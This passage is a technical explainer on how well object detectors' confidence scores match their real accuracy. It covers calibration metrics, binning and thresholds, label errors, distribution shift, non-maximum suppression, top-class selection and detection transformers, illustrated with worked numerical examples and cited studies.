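Calibration error also depends on where the evaluator cuts off the list of detections. Kuzucu and colleagues found that recent studies usually compute calibration error (D-ECE) on detections that score above 0.30, but average precision on the 100 highest-scoring detections in each image. A user who runs the detector at one threshold gets a single list, so the published calibration and accuracy figures may not both apply to it.

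A fixed threshold of 0.30 also favours some detectors over others. In one of their comparisons, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE of five detectors at 0.30 and the best at 0.70. In another, at 0.30, Cal-DETR, which was trained specifically for better calibration, beat a simple correction applied after training, but it lost to that correction at all the other thresholds.

Average precision does not help in choosing the cut-off, because extra low-scoring detections never reduce it. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania report that ATSS, a common detector that examines the image in a single pass, returned an average of 86.4 detections per image on COCO photographs containing an average of 7.3 objects. To test how extra detections affect calibration error, they added dummy detections to the output of two detectors. Each dummy was one pixel in size and had a random class and a score of 0. None could match an object,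 so a score of 0 was exactly right. LaECE fell as they added more dummies, while average precision stayed the same. Adding 100 dummies to the worked example would reduce its D-ECE from 0.13 to 0.065 without improving any useful detection.

Both teams therefore choose a separate threshold for each detector, using the Localisation Recall Precision (LRP) error:

LRP = (false detections + missed objects + sum of the location errors of correct detections) / (false detections + missed objects + correct detections)

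With an IoU threshold of 0.5, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania define the location error as (1 − IoU) / 0.5, so a box with an IoU of 0.8 contributes 0.4. The worked example has 69 correct and 31 false detections. If every correct box had an IoU of 0.8 and the detector also missed 20 objects, its LRP would be (31 + 20 + 69 × 0.4) / 120, or about 0.66. A confidence threshold that is too low adds false detections and one that is too high adds misses, so LRP is usually lowest somewhere in between. Kuzucu and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes LRP on a set of validation images, then measure calibration and LRP on the detections that remain at that threshold. Misses affect the reported LRP but not the calibration error.

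Even with the list settled, an evaluator has to decide whether each detection or each image gets equal weight. Suppose one cluttered image has 20 detections that are each off by 0.4 and a clean image has one that is off by 0.1. The average over detections is 0.39 and the average over images is 0.25. Zhang and Su favour images, on the ground that an operator inspects images, and a cluttered picture shouldn't count twenty times as much as a clean one. For software that acts on every box separately, the average over detections seems the better choice. (A third option, averaging over real objects, comes up in the next-but-one section.)

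### What the averages hide

The number of bins also changes D-ECE. If the worked example had one bin instead of two, the average confidence would be 0.74 and the precision 0.69. D-ECE would then be 0.05 instead of 0.13, because the overconfidence at 0.90 and the underconfidence at 0.50 would partly cancel.

Narrower bins prevent such cancellation but contain fewer detections, so chance alone can create gaps between score and precision. If a perfectly calibrated detector has 25 detections in a bin, all scored 0.5, the number of correct ones will vary around 12.5, and the gap will average about 0.08. Küppers and colleagues warn that D-ECE values computed with different numbers of bins can't be compared directly. Instead of using bins, Popordanoska and colleagues estimate precision at each score from all the other detections, giving more weight to those with similar scores. Their estimate of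 calibration error approaches the true value as data accumulates, which binned estimates often fail to do.

Because D-ECE weights each bin by its size, it can hide a serious error in a small bin. Suppose 950 detections score around 0.3 and are perfectly calibrated, while 50 score 0.95 and only 60% of those are correct. The gap in the high-scoring bin is 0.35, but D-ECE is only 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175. *Beyond ECE* (2026) argues that low-confidence predictions dominate the equivalent measure for classifiers, and that it misses errors at high confidence, where they are most harmful. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests reporting the largest gap in any bin, here 0.35, for applications that can't tolerate big errors. But the largest gap is also the figure most affected by chance, since it may come from a bin with only a few detections.

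Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a detector gives 100 detections a score of 0.70. Half are near the centre of the image, and 45 of those 50 are correct. The other half are near the edge, and 25 of those 50 are correct. Overall, 70 of the 100 are correct, so D-ECE is zero. But the score is 0.20 too low near the centre, where 90% of detections are correct, and 0.20 too high near the edge, where 50% are correct.

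Küppers and colleagues found that the calibration error of R-FCN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, increased towards the edges of the image, where they point out that a pedestrian stepping into the road first appears. Their full version of D-ECE therefore sorts detections by position and size as well as by score. In one test on the detector SSD, a correction based on scores alone reduced the ordinary D-ECE to 1.3%. When they also binned detections by box width and height, the same corrected scores had an error of 10.7%. Some of that error is noise from having many more bins, but a correction that also used box size reduced it to 4.7% on the same bins, so most of the hidden error was real.

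Finer binning soon leaves too few detections in each bin. With five bins each for score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height, there are 3,125 bins, and Küppers and colleagues left out any with fewer than eight detections. Lane describes an alternative, the grouping diagram, which splits the detections in each bin into two groups whose hit rates differ as much as possible and plots both. To make one, the evaluator needs access to features of the input, which many systems don't provide.

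Kuzucu and colleagues also propose LaACE0, which measures the difference between score and IoU for each detection separately instead of averaging within bins. After correction, one detector's scores on COCO matched the fit of its boxes well on average (LaECE0 of 7.7%) but were far off for a typical box (LaACE0 of 23.1%).

A detector can have no calibration error even though its scores are useless. Overall precision in the worked example is 0.69, so if the detector gave all 100 detections a score of 0.69, its D-ECE would be zero. But the user could no longer tell the better detections from the worse ones, and raising the threshold would either remove no detections or remove all of them. The original scores had a D-ECE of 0.13 but were more useful, because they separated a group that was 75% correct from one that was 60% correct.

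### When the labels are wrong or disputed

All these measures treat the hand-drawn boxes as the truth. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four standard datasets, with instructions to mark every visible object. The number of labelled objects rose by 40% on COCO's validation images, from 36,781 to 51,487, and by 60% on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes.

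Those totals overstate the number of plain mistakes because they include crowds and distant regions that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled, as well as many tiny objects. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80% agreement on the class, the missing labels on COCO fell from 44.1% of the original total to 7.3%. The new labels are also incomplete. Experts who checked a sample estimated that those for KITTI still omit 11.6% of the visible objects, compared with 41.5% for the old ones.

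When a label is missing, a correct detection is counted as false, which makes the detector look more overconfident than it is. In the worked example, 15 of the 60 detections with scores around 0.90 were counted as false. If six of those 15 were real people the annotators had missed, precision would be 51 out of 60, or 0.85. The gap at 0.90 would shrink from 0.15 to 0.05, and D-ECE would fall from 0.13 to 0.07.

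The re-annotated data show some sign of this. Grounding DINO's average precision on KITTI rose from 29.2 to 39.4 under the new labels. Penquitt and colleagues say this was probably because boxes that had counted as false now matched a labelled object. On COCO it fell from 56.9 to 52.1, mainly because the new labels revealed more objects that the detector had missed. Extra misses don't affect D-ECE, so a detector's average precision could fall under better labels while its calibration error improved.

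Some images have no single right label. Suppose seven in ten annotators call a blurry animal a dog and three call it a cat. Datasets usually keep the majority answer, "dog". If the same happens with every similar picture, a score of 1.0 for "dog" looks perfectly calibrated, although a randomly chosen annotator would disagree 30% of the time. Tao and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small artificial classification task in which one group of examples had this 70/30 split. A standard correction, fitted to the majority labels, cut the calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the full spread of annotators' answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

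Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 answers for each object and recorded the share of answers for each class, such as 70% dog and 30% cat. These shares are biased because annotators saw a suggested class and tended to accept it. For kitchen objects on COCO, the suggestion raised the share for the suggested class by 16.8 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced this increase to 7.2 points.

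The share of annotators who choose an answer doesn't necessarily match the chance that the answer is right, either. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that a 60% vote share is calibrated only if the chosen answer is right in 60% of such cases. Researchers can check this when there is an independent fact to compare against, such as a biopsy result for a skin lesion. When annotators disagree about how to apply a definition, the share describes what people would say, and there may be nothing further to check it against.

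Annotators can disagree even about whether there is an object to label. In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (Campi, Tondo and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked the healthy organoids (lab-grown clumps of tumour tissue) in the same 80 microscope images. One marked about 60 per image and the other about 40. Their agreement, measured by the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), was 0.63 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Both started from the same computer-generated boxes, so they might have agreed even less if they had worked from scratch.

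Calibration also depended on how the researchers used the two sets of labels in training. A group of 20 models trained on a random mixture of both experts' labels had a D-ECE of 0.15. When each of 20 models learned from only one expert's labels and the researchers averaged their scores, the D-ECE was 0.08. The averaged score was lower for objects that only one expert's models reported. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test set had only 20 images, which the experts had labelled jointly.

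An F1 score of 0.63 between sets of 60 and 40 implies that the experts agreed on roughly 32 organoids per image. Suppose a detector reproduced the first expert's boxes exactly and gave each a score of 0.53. About 53% of its detections (32 of 60) would be correct according to the second expert's labels, so its calibration would be almost perfect. If the first expert's labels were used instead, every detection would be correct and the D-ECE would be 0.47.

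## How far scores are from the observed rate of correct detections

In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues tested 14 detectors on COCO photographs similar to those the detectors had learned from. They measured the error in the scores with LaECE0, which compares the average score of a group of detections with the average IoU of their boxes. Without correction, the detectors' errors ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 percentage points.

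UP-DETR, which is overconfident, had the largest error. If it were off by the same amount at every score, its boxes scored around 0.90 would have an average IoU of about 0.56, counting a box that matches no object as 0. The table shows seven of the 14 detectors. LaACE0 is the average gap between each box's score and its IoU.

| Detector | Average precision | LaECE0 | LaACE0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP-DETR | 42.9 | 34.4 | 35.2 |
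| Faster R-CNN | 40.1 | 27.0 | 29.9 |
| ATSS | 43.1 | 19.1 | 34.0 |
| EVA | 64.5 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| Grounding DINO | 58.3 | 13.8 | 27.5 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.1 | 12.7 | 27.1 |
| Co-DETR | 64.5 | 10.8 | 23.0 |

A detector's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. EVA and Co-DETR have the same average precision, but EVA's calibration error is more than 50% higher than Co-DETR's. UP-DETR and Deformable DETR are about equally accurate, but UP-DETR's calibration error is almost three times Deformable DETR's.

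UP-DETR's error is nearly the same for single boxes as for groups, which can happen only if almost all the boxes in a group are off in the same direction. ATSS has a much larger error for single boxes than for groups, so many of its boxes fit better than their score and many fit worse, and these errors partly cancel within a group.

Deformable DETR had a D-ECE, which compares scores with precision instead of fit, of 12.8 points on COCO for detections scoring above 0.30. An error of that size at a score of around 0.70 would mean that about 57% of detections are correct if the detector is overconfident there, or about 83% if it is underconfident. In 2020, Küppers and colleagues measured a similar error of 11.7 points for R-FCN on COCO, using a slightly stricter IoU threshold of 0.6.

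As an earlier section described, memorising labels during training pushes scores towards 0 and 1, while focal loss pulls them towards the middle. In the 2023 study that introduced LaECE, Oksuz and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN, which trains with cross-entropy, was overconfident and had an error of 43.3 points. ATSS and Deformable DETR, which use focal loss, had errors of 15.7 and 15.9. RS R-CNN, whose loss trains it to rank its detections well, had an error of 32.0. These detectors also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

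The training schedule can matter as much as the detector's design. Several calibration studies trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, using settings meant for COCO, which has about 40 times as many training images. This gave a D-ECE of 13.8. Kuzucu and colleagues trained it four times longer on larger images, and D-ECE fell to 2.9 while average precision rose from 26.8 to 36.1. The original run had evidently stopped too soon, though longer training can encourage memorisation in other cases.

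On the same dataset, Deformable DETR's LaECE0 was 20.3. The two results are compatible because a score that matches the chance of being correct is usually higher than the average fit, and because LaECE0 weights rare and common classes equally.

Detectors that place three-dimensional boxes for self-driving cars have similar problems. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports a D-ECE of 8.6 for a detector that uses six cameras and 15.5 for one that uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. The LiDAR detector was far more accurate (average precision of 54.5 against 38.3) but worse calibrated. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for COCO, because the study uses the distance between box centres instead of IoU to decide whether a detection is correct.

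### Errors by position, size and class

Calibration error can vary widely among a detector's detections, and a single figure for the detector does not show this. R-FCN's calibration error, for example, grows towards the edges of the image, as the previous section described. Küppers and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an artificial example in which precision and score both fall towards the edge, but at different rates. A detector might correctly give a half-visible pedestrian a lower score, but lower it by too much or too little.

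Box size has a similar effect. In *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) divided the "person" detections of CenterNet, which locates objects by their centre points, into three groups by box size and plotted success rate against confidence for each group. The curves differed, so the chance that a detection with a given score was correct depended on the size of its box. Much the same pattern appeared on the images CenterNet was trained on, so the bias isn't just a result of testing on new images.

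The bias also affects ranking, because detections of all sizes compete in one list. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the true chances that the detections are correct, in order of score. If the outcomes are independent, then

expected average precision = (1 / number of objects) × sum over i of Pᵢ × (1 + P₁ + … + Pᵢ₋₁) / i

Gilg and colleagues prove that expected average precision is highest when detections are ranked by their true chance of being correct. Suppose an image has two objects, and the detector reports a small box with a score of 0.7 and a large one with a score of 0.6. If the small box has a 50% chance of being correct and the large one an 80% chance, the expected average precision is 0.55. Ranking the large box first raises it to 0.625.

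In practice, the damage to ranking is small. Gilg and colleagues adjusted the scores separately for each size group in nine detectors. Average precision on COCO rose by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, even when they chose the settings with hindsight. The gain was smallest for larger models and two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN.

Resizing the whole image also changes what the scores mean. Developers sometimes run a detector on several differently sized copies of an image and pool the results. Doing this with CenterNet gave an average precision of 44.95. Adjusting the pooled scores for box size raised it to 45.08, but adjusting the scores from each copy separately before pooling raised it to 45.43. This suggests that scores from shrunken and enlarged copies aren't interchangeable.

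Errors also differ between classes. *Query2Uncertainty* reports that fitting one scale and shift to the LiDAR detector's raw outputs for all ten classes reduced its D-ECE from 15.5 to 10.1. Fitting a separate scale and shift for each class instead reduced it to 2.3. If the scores had been wrong in the same way for every class, the single correction would have worked nearly as well.

### The scores that aren't shown

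Some software also uses the scores below the top one. For example, it might use the 0.4 score for "e-scooter rider" on a box labelled "pedestrian" at 0.6. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) tested these lower scores in DETR and Faster R-CNN, both of which include "background" as a class.

The researchers first adapted the detectors to detect only giraffes and elephants. DETR's top scores looked well calibrated, with an error of 1.9 points, but the error over all its class scores was 5.3 points. Faster R-CNN's errors were 6.1 and 14.0 points. Scores were too high for giraffe and elephant and too low for background, so averaging the curves for the three classes hid much of the problem.

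With all 80 COCO classes, the error was instead higher for the top scores than for all scores: 4.6 against 3.0 for DETR, and 8.7 against 3.6 for Faster R-CNN. One likely reason is that most of the 80 scores for any box are correctly close to zero, which keeps the overall error low even if the few scores that matter are wrong. The low overall error is therefore weak evidence that the second- or third-highest score is reliable.

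DETR's 4.6 can't be compared with the D-ECE values above either. DETR always returns 100 candidates per image, and the researchers included the many it assigned to background, most of which were easy cases.

The same study found that the direction of the error can depend on when the scores are checked. Faster R-CNN's object scores were too low before the detector filtered its candidates and removed duplicates, and too high afterwards. For example, suppose ten candidates all score 0.6, with eight on the same giraffe and two on separate patches of background. If every candidate on the giraffe counts as correct, 80% are correct and a score of 0.6 is too low. Removing the duplicates doesn't change the scores, but it leaves one box on the giraffe and two on background, so only 33% are correct and 0.6 is too high.

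### Images unlike the training data

Deployed detectors often process images that differ from their training data, which researchers call distribution shift. In their survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) trace it to changes in weather, lighting and sensors, in how common each class is, and in the layout and scale of scenes. They also point out that shift can cause errors before classification. If the detector no longer places a candidate box on an object, improving the later stages can't recover that object.

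Kuzucu and colleagues measured Deformable DETR on several kinds of unfamiliar images, again without correcting its scores. They trained one version on COCO and another on Cityscapes. The corrupted sets add effects such as blur, noise or artificial fog to the ordinary test images. Obj45K contains 45,000 photographs from a different collection that show the same kinds of objects as COCO. LRP, the detection error defined earlier, includes missed objects.

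| Test images | Calibration error (LaECE0) | Detection error (LRP) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 57.3 |
| Corrupted COCO | 14.6 | 71.5 |
| Obj45K | 16.4 | 72.0 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 57.2 |
| Corrupted Cityscapes | 21.4 | 80.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 69.4 |

Detection got much worse on all the unfamiliar images, but calibration error rose by less than four points on three of the image sets and fell in fog. If fog makes the detector miss difficult objects, the calibration error leaves them out, and the scores of the remaining easy ones can look no worse than before.

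*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a result from Oksuz and colleagues. A version of Faster R-CNN trained on one driving dataset and tested on another missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its detections were false (with a lenient IoU threshold of 0.1).

Unfamiliar images can also be easier for a detector. The 2022 review tested its giraffe and elephant detectors on photographs from another collection, which had fewer objects per image and objects about 50% bigger. Both detectors were slightly better calibrated on these photographs. On a harder set of ten traffic classes, the error of the top scores rose from 3.6 to 6.7 points for DETR and from 5.7 to 13.5 points for Faster R-CNN.

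The researchers also calculated the entropy of each prediction to look for a warning sign in the scores. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over several classes and low when one class has nearly all of it. It looked much the same on the new traffic images as on the familiar ones, even though Faster R-CNN's calibration error had more than doubled.

Calibration worsened similarly for the two 3D detectors in *Query2Uncertainty*. Averaged over ten kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, D-ECE rose from 8.6 to 13.0 for the camera detector and from 15.5 to 22.5 for the LiDAR detector. A change of city seems to have mattered less. A camera detector trained only on scenes from Boston had a D-ECE of 10.1 in Singapore, though this is a rough comparison because it was trained on different data from the first camera detector.

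Taylor and colleagues show that a detector with a fixed threshold can miss more objects when conditions change. They used YOLOv8x, an earlier Ultralytics model, and chose a threshold that kept missed objects to 20% on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% with the same threshold. In another test, they chose one threshold to keep misses to 20% across photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and blowing sand. With that threshold, the detector missed 25% of the objects in fog. The network was the same throughout, but more real objects scored below the threshold at night and in fog.

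### Objects that aren't on the list

Every detection on an image with no listed objects is false, so ideally all scores on such an image would be very low. Oksuz and colleagues tested whether scores are at least lower on these images than on images with listed objects. They collected 45,000 images with objects from the COCO classes and 110,000 without any. For each image, they computed one uncertainty value by averaging 1 minus the score over the three most confident detections.

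They reported the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each possible uncertainty cut-off, the curve shows the share of unfamiliar images it catches and the share of familiar ones it wrongly flags. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

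Suppose three familiar images have average top scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 0.2. The familiar image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

All four detectors in the main test had an AUROC between 94.1% and 94.8%. The result depended on how much the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones:

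| Images without listed objects | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (Objects365) | 83.7–85.7% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 97.4–98.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.4–99.8% |

The scores were very informative even on the everyday photographs, but in about 15% of pairs, the image with nothing to find had the more confident detections.

When the researchers averaged over all the detections in an image, up to 100 of them, AUROC fell to between 84% and 86%, because most detections are low-scoring noise. More elaborate measures were no better overall. In a further test, two of the detectors also output an uncertainty estimate for each box's position, but those estimates gave an AUROC of only 85% to 88%.

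Oksuz and colleagues attribute the good results to training on background. A detector may be trained on about a thousand times as many candidates without an object as with one, so it learns to give low scores to most things outside the classes it is meant to detect.

The 2022 review drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from similar behaviour. It found that DETR and Faster R-CNN assigned unknown objects to background with high probability, and so couldn't identify them. It gives the example of a self-driving car whose detector was trained only on traffic classes. When the car meets a flock of sheep, the detector classifies them as background, as it would an empty road.

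Oksuz and colleagues were testing whether an image contains anything familiar, and low scores everywhere are a good sign that it doesn't. The review was instead about whether an unknown object is present, which low scores can't establish. Oksuz and colleagues' unfamiliar images also contained no listed objects. If three cars were on the road with the sheep, the three top scores would probably be high, and the image would pass as familiar.

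A high AUROC also does not rule out confident false detections. If familiar images all had top scores of 0.95 and unfamiliar ones all had 0.85, AUROC would be 100%, but every unfamiliar image would produce false detections at any threshold up to 0.85. Liang and colleagues fooled SAM 3 with edited pictures, which shows that look-alikes can cross a fixed threshold.

### Good order, wrong values

Scores can be far off as probabilities and still put detections in a useful order. Kuzucu and colleagues replaced UP-DETR's scores with corrected values that kept the detections of each class in essentially the same order. This cut the calibration error, LaECE0, from 34.4 to 8.2, while the detection error barely changed, from 55.8 to 55.9. Since the order stayed nearly the same, most of the original calibration error must have come from the score values themselves.

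The order of scores can also help show which images a detector handles poorly. Oksuz and colleagues sorted images by the uncertainty of Faster R-CNN's top three detections and found that average precision fell as uncertainty rose. Uncertainty also increased with the severity of blur, noise and other corruption. A user could therefore have a person check the images with the most uncertain detections, without treating any score as a probability.

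Two detectors can rank images about equally well by score and still differ in how well a cut-off fixed in advance works. On driving images, ATSS and Faster R-CNN were about equally good at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, with AUROCs of 97.6% and 97.3%. Oksuz and colleagues then set one cut-off for each detector, using familiar images with the objects blanked out in place of unfamiliar ones. On a measure that combines the share of familiar images accepted with the share of unfamiliar ones rejected, ATSS scored 85.8% and Faster R-CNN 91.0%.

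The ranking of detections by score is far from perfect. In the FCOS experiment described earlier, replacing the scores with the true IoU almost doubled average precision without changing the boxes.

Difficult conditions make the ranking less useful. To keep misses to 20% at night, Taylor and colleagues had to lower YOLOv8x's threshold until it produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. This is partly because 11% to 18% of objects across their tests had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001, so meeting the target meant keeping roughly 90% to 98% of the objects the detector had located. The lowest-scoring of those objects ranked below dozens of false detections.

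## How the detector picks which box and label to report

YOLO26's dense path computes 672,000 class scores for one image, and the user may see five of them. Ultralytics' published code makes the selection in four steps:

1. For each of the 8,400 candidate boxes, take the highest of the 80 class scores as the confidence score, and its class as the label.
2. Discard every box that doesn't score above the operating threshold (0.25 by default).
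3. Remove overlapping boxes by non-maximum suppression (NMS).
4. Keep the highest-scoring boxes that are left, up to a maximum of 300.

These steps use only the scores and the box coordinates, not the image, so an inflated score helps a box at every stage.

YOLO26 also has an output path that skips the third step. Jocher and colleagues describe that path as the default, but according to the current Ultralytics documentation, prediction uses the dense path with NMS unless the user sets `nms=False`.

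### Non-maximum suppression

The dense path's training rewards up to ten good candidates per object, so it usually produces several boxes for the same person. NMS thins them out as follows:

1. Keep the highest-scoring box.
2. Remove every other box whose IoU with it is above a set limit (0.5 by default).
3. Repeat with the boxes that remain, until none are left to process.

The NMS limit applies to the overlap between two of the detector's own boxes. It is separate from the IoU threshold for a correct detection, which applies to the overlap between a detector's box and a hand-drawn one, although both are often 0.5.

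Suppose three "person" boxes have the same height and are each 100 pixels wide:

| Box | Horizontal position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 100 | 0.90 |
| B | 25 to 125 | 0.80 |
| C | 50 to 150 | 0.70 |

Boxes A and B have an IoU of 0.60, as do B and C, while A and C have an IoU of 0.33. NMS keeps A first and removes B. It then keeps C, because C doesn't overlap A enough to be removed and B is already gone, so the user sees two people.

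If B had scored 0.95, NMS would have kept B and removed the other two, and the user would see one person. Changing one score can therefore change the count even when the boxes stay the same. The count also depends on the limit. With the original scores, a limit of 0.3 leaves only A, and a limit of 0.7 leaves all three boxes. For rotated boxes, Ultralytics uses a faster variant in which a box can remove others even if a higher-scoring box removes it. On these three boxes, it would keep only A.

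NMS can also delete the box around a real person. If two people stand side by side and their equal-sized boxes are offset by less than a third of their width, the IoU is above 0.5, and a limit of 0.5 removes the lower-scoring box. Ultralytics suggests raising the limit to 0.7 when neighbours vanish in crowds. Both boxes then survive if the offset is more than about 18% of the width, but more duplicates get through. In the company's street photograph, limits of 0.3 and 0.5 both leave five boxes, and 0.95 leaves eight.

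In that photograph, the second box on the half-visible pedestrian scores 0.18 and has an IoU of 0.57 with the first. NMS with a limit of 0.5 should have removed it, so the company probably made the list with a higher limit or the path that skips NMS.

NMS keeps the box with the highest score, which may not be the one that fits best. Suppose one box is shifted sideways from a real person by 35% of its width and scores 0.90, while another is shifted 5% in the same direction and scores 0.85. The first has an IoU of 0.48 with the person, the second has 0.90, and the two have 0.54 with each other. NMS deletes the second box, even though it fits better. At the usual IoU threshold for a correct detection, the remaining box counts as a false detection and the person counts as missed.

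A milder version, soft-NMS, lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. It multiplies each one by

e^(−IoU² / σ)

where σ (sigma) sets how gentle the reduction is. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, found that σ = 0.2 worked best for a version of Faster R-CNN. With that setting, box C drops from 0.70 to 0.40 because of its overlap with A. Box B drops from 0.80 to 0.13 because of A, and then to 0.02 because of C. A user who sees "person 40%" on box C is therefore looking at the network's estimate multiplied by a penalty that someone chose by hand.

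### One label per box, or several

The first of the four steps discards 79 of the 80 class scores for every box. Some detectors instead treat each combination of box and class as a separate detection and report every one that passes the threshold.

Suppose a detector with sigmoid scores gives one box 0.64 for dog and 0.62 for person. If it reports only the top class, it shows "dog 64%", but if it reports every class above the threshold, it also shows "person 62%" on the same box. Softmax scores add up to 1, so at most one class can score above 0.5, and the two designs give the same result at any threshold of 0.5 or more.

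The design a user gets depends on the software. Faster R-CNN is available in Detectron2, a detection library from Meta, and in torchvision, whose code appears in Debian's *roi_heads.py*. The DETR code in MMDetection's *Source code for mmdet.models.dense_heads.detr_head* includes both designs and uses one or the other depending on how the network computes its scores. Kornia, another vision library, has a version of RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR.

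| Software | Labels for one box | Removal of overlapping boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, dense path | top class only | NMS within each class |
| Ultralytics, path without NMS | can be several | none |
| Detectron2, Faster R-CNN | every class above the threshold | NMS within each class |
| torchvision, Faster R-CNN | every class above the threshold | NMS within each class |
| MMDetection, DETR with softmax | top class only | none |
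| MMDetection, DETR with sigmoid | can be several | none |
| Kornia, RT-DETR | top class only | none |

The same model can handle labels differently in two libraries. According to a comment in Kornia's code, the original RT-DETR code allows several classes per box, whereas Kornia's keeps one. Switching YOLO26 to its NMS-free path can also bring back second labels that the dense path would have dropped.

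### Suppression within a class and across classes

All the tools in the table that use NMS apply it to each class separately by default. PyTorch's *torchvision.ops.batched nms* describes a function that handles all the classes in one call but never lets a box of one class remove a box of another. Ultralytics gets the same result by shifting every box by 7,680 pixels times its class number before running NMS. "Person" is class 0 and "bus" is class 5, so bus boxes move by 38,400 pixels and can't overlap any person boxes.

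Suppressing boxes separately for each label keeps real objects that overlap, such as a rider and a horse, but it also allows contradictory labels on one object. If one candidate box on an animal has the top label "dog" at 0.64 and a neighbouring candidate has "person" at 0.66, the user sees two boxes with different labels on the same animal.

The `agnostic_nms` setting in Ultralytics' software removes the shift, so NMS compares boxes across all classes. In the example, only "person 66%" would remain, and the other label would be removed for scoring two points lower. The rider's box could also be removed if it had an IoU above 0.5 with the horse's box. On the path without NMS, the same setting only stops one box from appearing under several names, and different boxes on the same animal can still have different labels.

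### The runner-up that isn't shown

Suppose two boxes both show "dog 64%". The second-highest score is 0.62 for person on the first box and 0.03 for cat on the second. The user sees the same result for both, but if the first box's dog score had been 0.61, it would have shown "person 62%" instead.

The confidence score of a sigmoid detector therefore gives no information about the margin over the second-highest class. A softmax score gives some, because a top score of 64% leaves at most 36% for any other class. When the top softmax score is below 50%, the second can be almost as high, such as 40% against 39%.

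Filtering by class doesn't bring the runner-up back. In Ultralytics' code, the class filter runs after the choice of the top class, and Ultralytics' standard prediction code doesn't turn on the option to keep several labels. A program that asks only for people would get nothing from the first box, even though its person score of 0.62 is well above the default threshold of 0.25. A neighbouring candidate might still have "person" as its top class, but nothing guarantees it. For software that must not overlook people, it would be safer to read the person score of each box directly than to rely on the winning label. (The next section covers patterns that people design to win the contest between classes.)

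### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high. Suppose two candidates each have a true chance of 0.5 of being correct, and the detector's estimate for each is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal odds and independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| First estimate | Second estimate | Higher estimate |
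|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The higher estimate averages (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.6, but the chosen candidate still has a 0.5 chance of being correct. The highest estimate averages 0.69 with five such candidates and 0.70 with ten.

The threshold has a similar effect. At 0.5, only the estimates of 0.7 pass, and half of those detections are wrong. Taking the top class, applying NMS and keeping the 300 highest-scoring boxes also favor scores that are too high.

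The amount of inflation in practice depends on how independent the errors are. Two candidates on the same pedestrian cover nearly the same pixels, so their errors are probably correlated. If the two estimates in the example always agreed, the higher one would average 0.5 and there would be no inflation. The example also assumes that a candidate scored 0.7 is no more likely to be correct than one scored 0.3. If each score equalled its candidate's chance of being correct given all the scores, the highest score would be accurate too. The inflation therefore comes from noise in the scores, and it appears when the detector picks the highest one.

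Like the removal of duplicates, this inflation can make a correction fitted to all the candidates inaccurate for the final list. It therefore makes sense to fit and test the correction on detections that have gone through the same selection as that list.

### Detection transformers

DETR, the detection transformer, avoids duplicates through its training. Hugging Face's *DETR* lists NMS among the complications of older detectors that the design removes. The network has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, and each outputs one box with one set of class scores. Deformable DETR has 300 slots, and a later variant, DINO, has 900.

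During training, the Hungarian algorithm pairs each hand-drawn box with exactly one slot, choosing the pairs that give the lowest total mismatch. The target for a paired slot is the object's class and box. The target for every other slot is "background", even if its box fits an object perfectly, so a second confident box on the same object adds to the training penalty. Because the slots exchange information across the network's layers, one slot can predict the object while the rest predict background.

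*Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) derives the scores that minimise this penalty. It calls the prediction from the slot meant for an object primary and the predictions from all other slots secondary. If the slot that will get the object is certain, the penalty is lowest when the primary prediction matches the true class probabilities and the secondary ones put all their probability on background. For an object that annotators would call a dog 70% of the time and a wolf 30% of the time, the primary prediction should be 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for wolf.

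The pairing isn't always certain, however. If a slot has a probability P of being paired with the object, its best total score for all the object classes is

P / (P + w × (1 − P))

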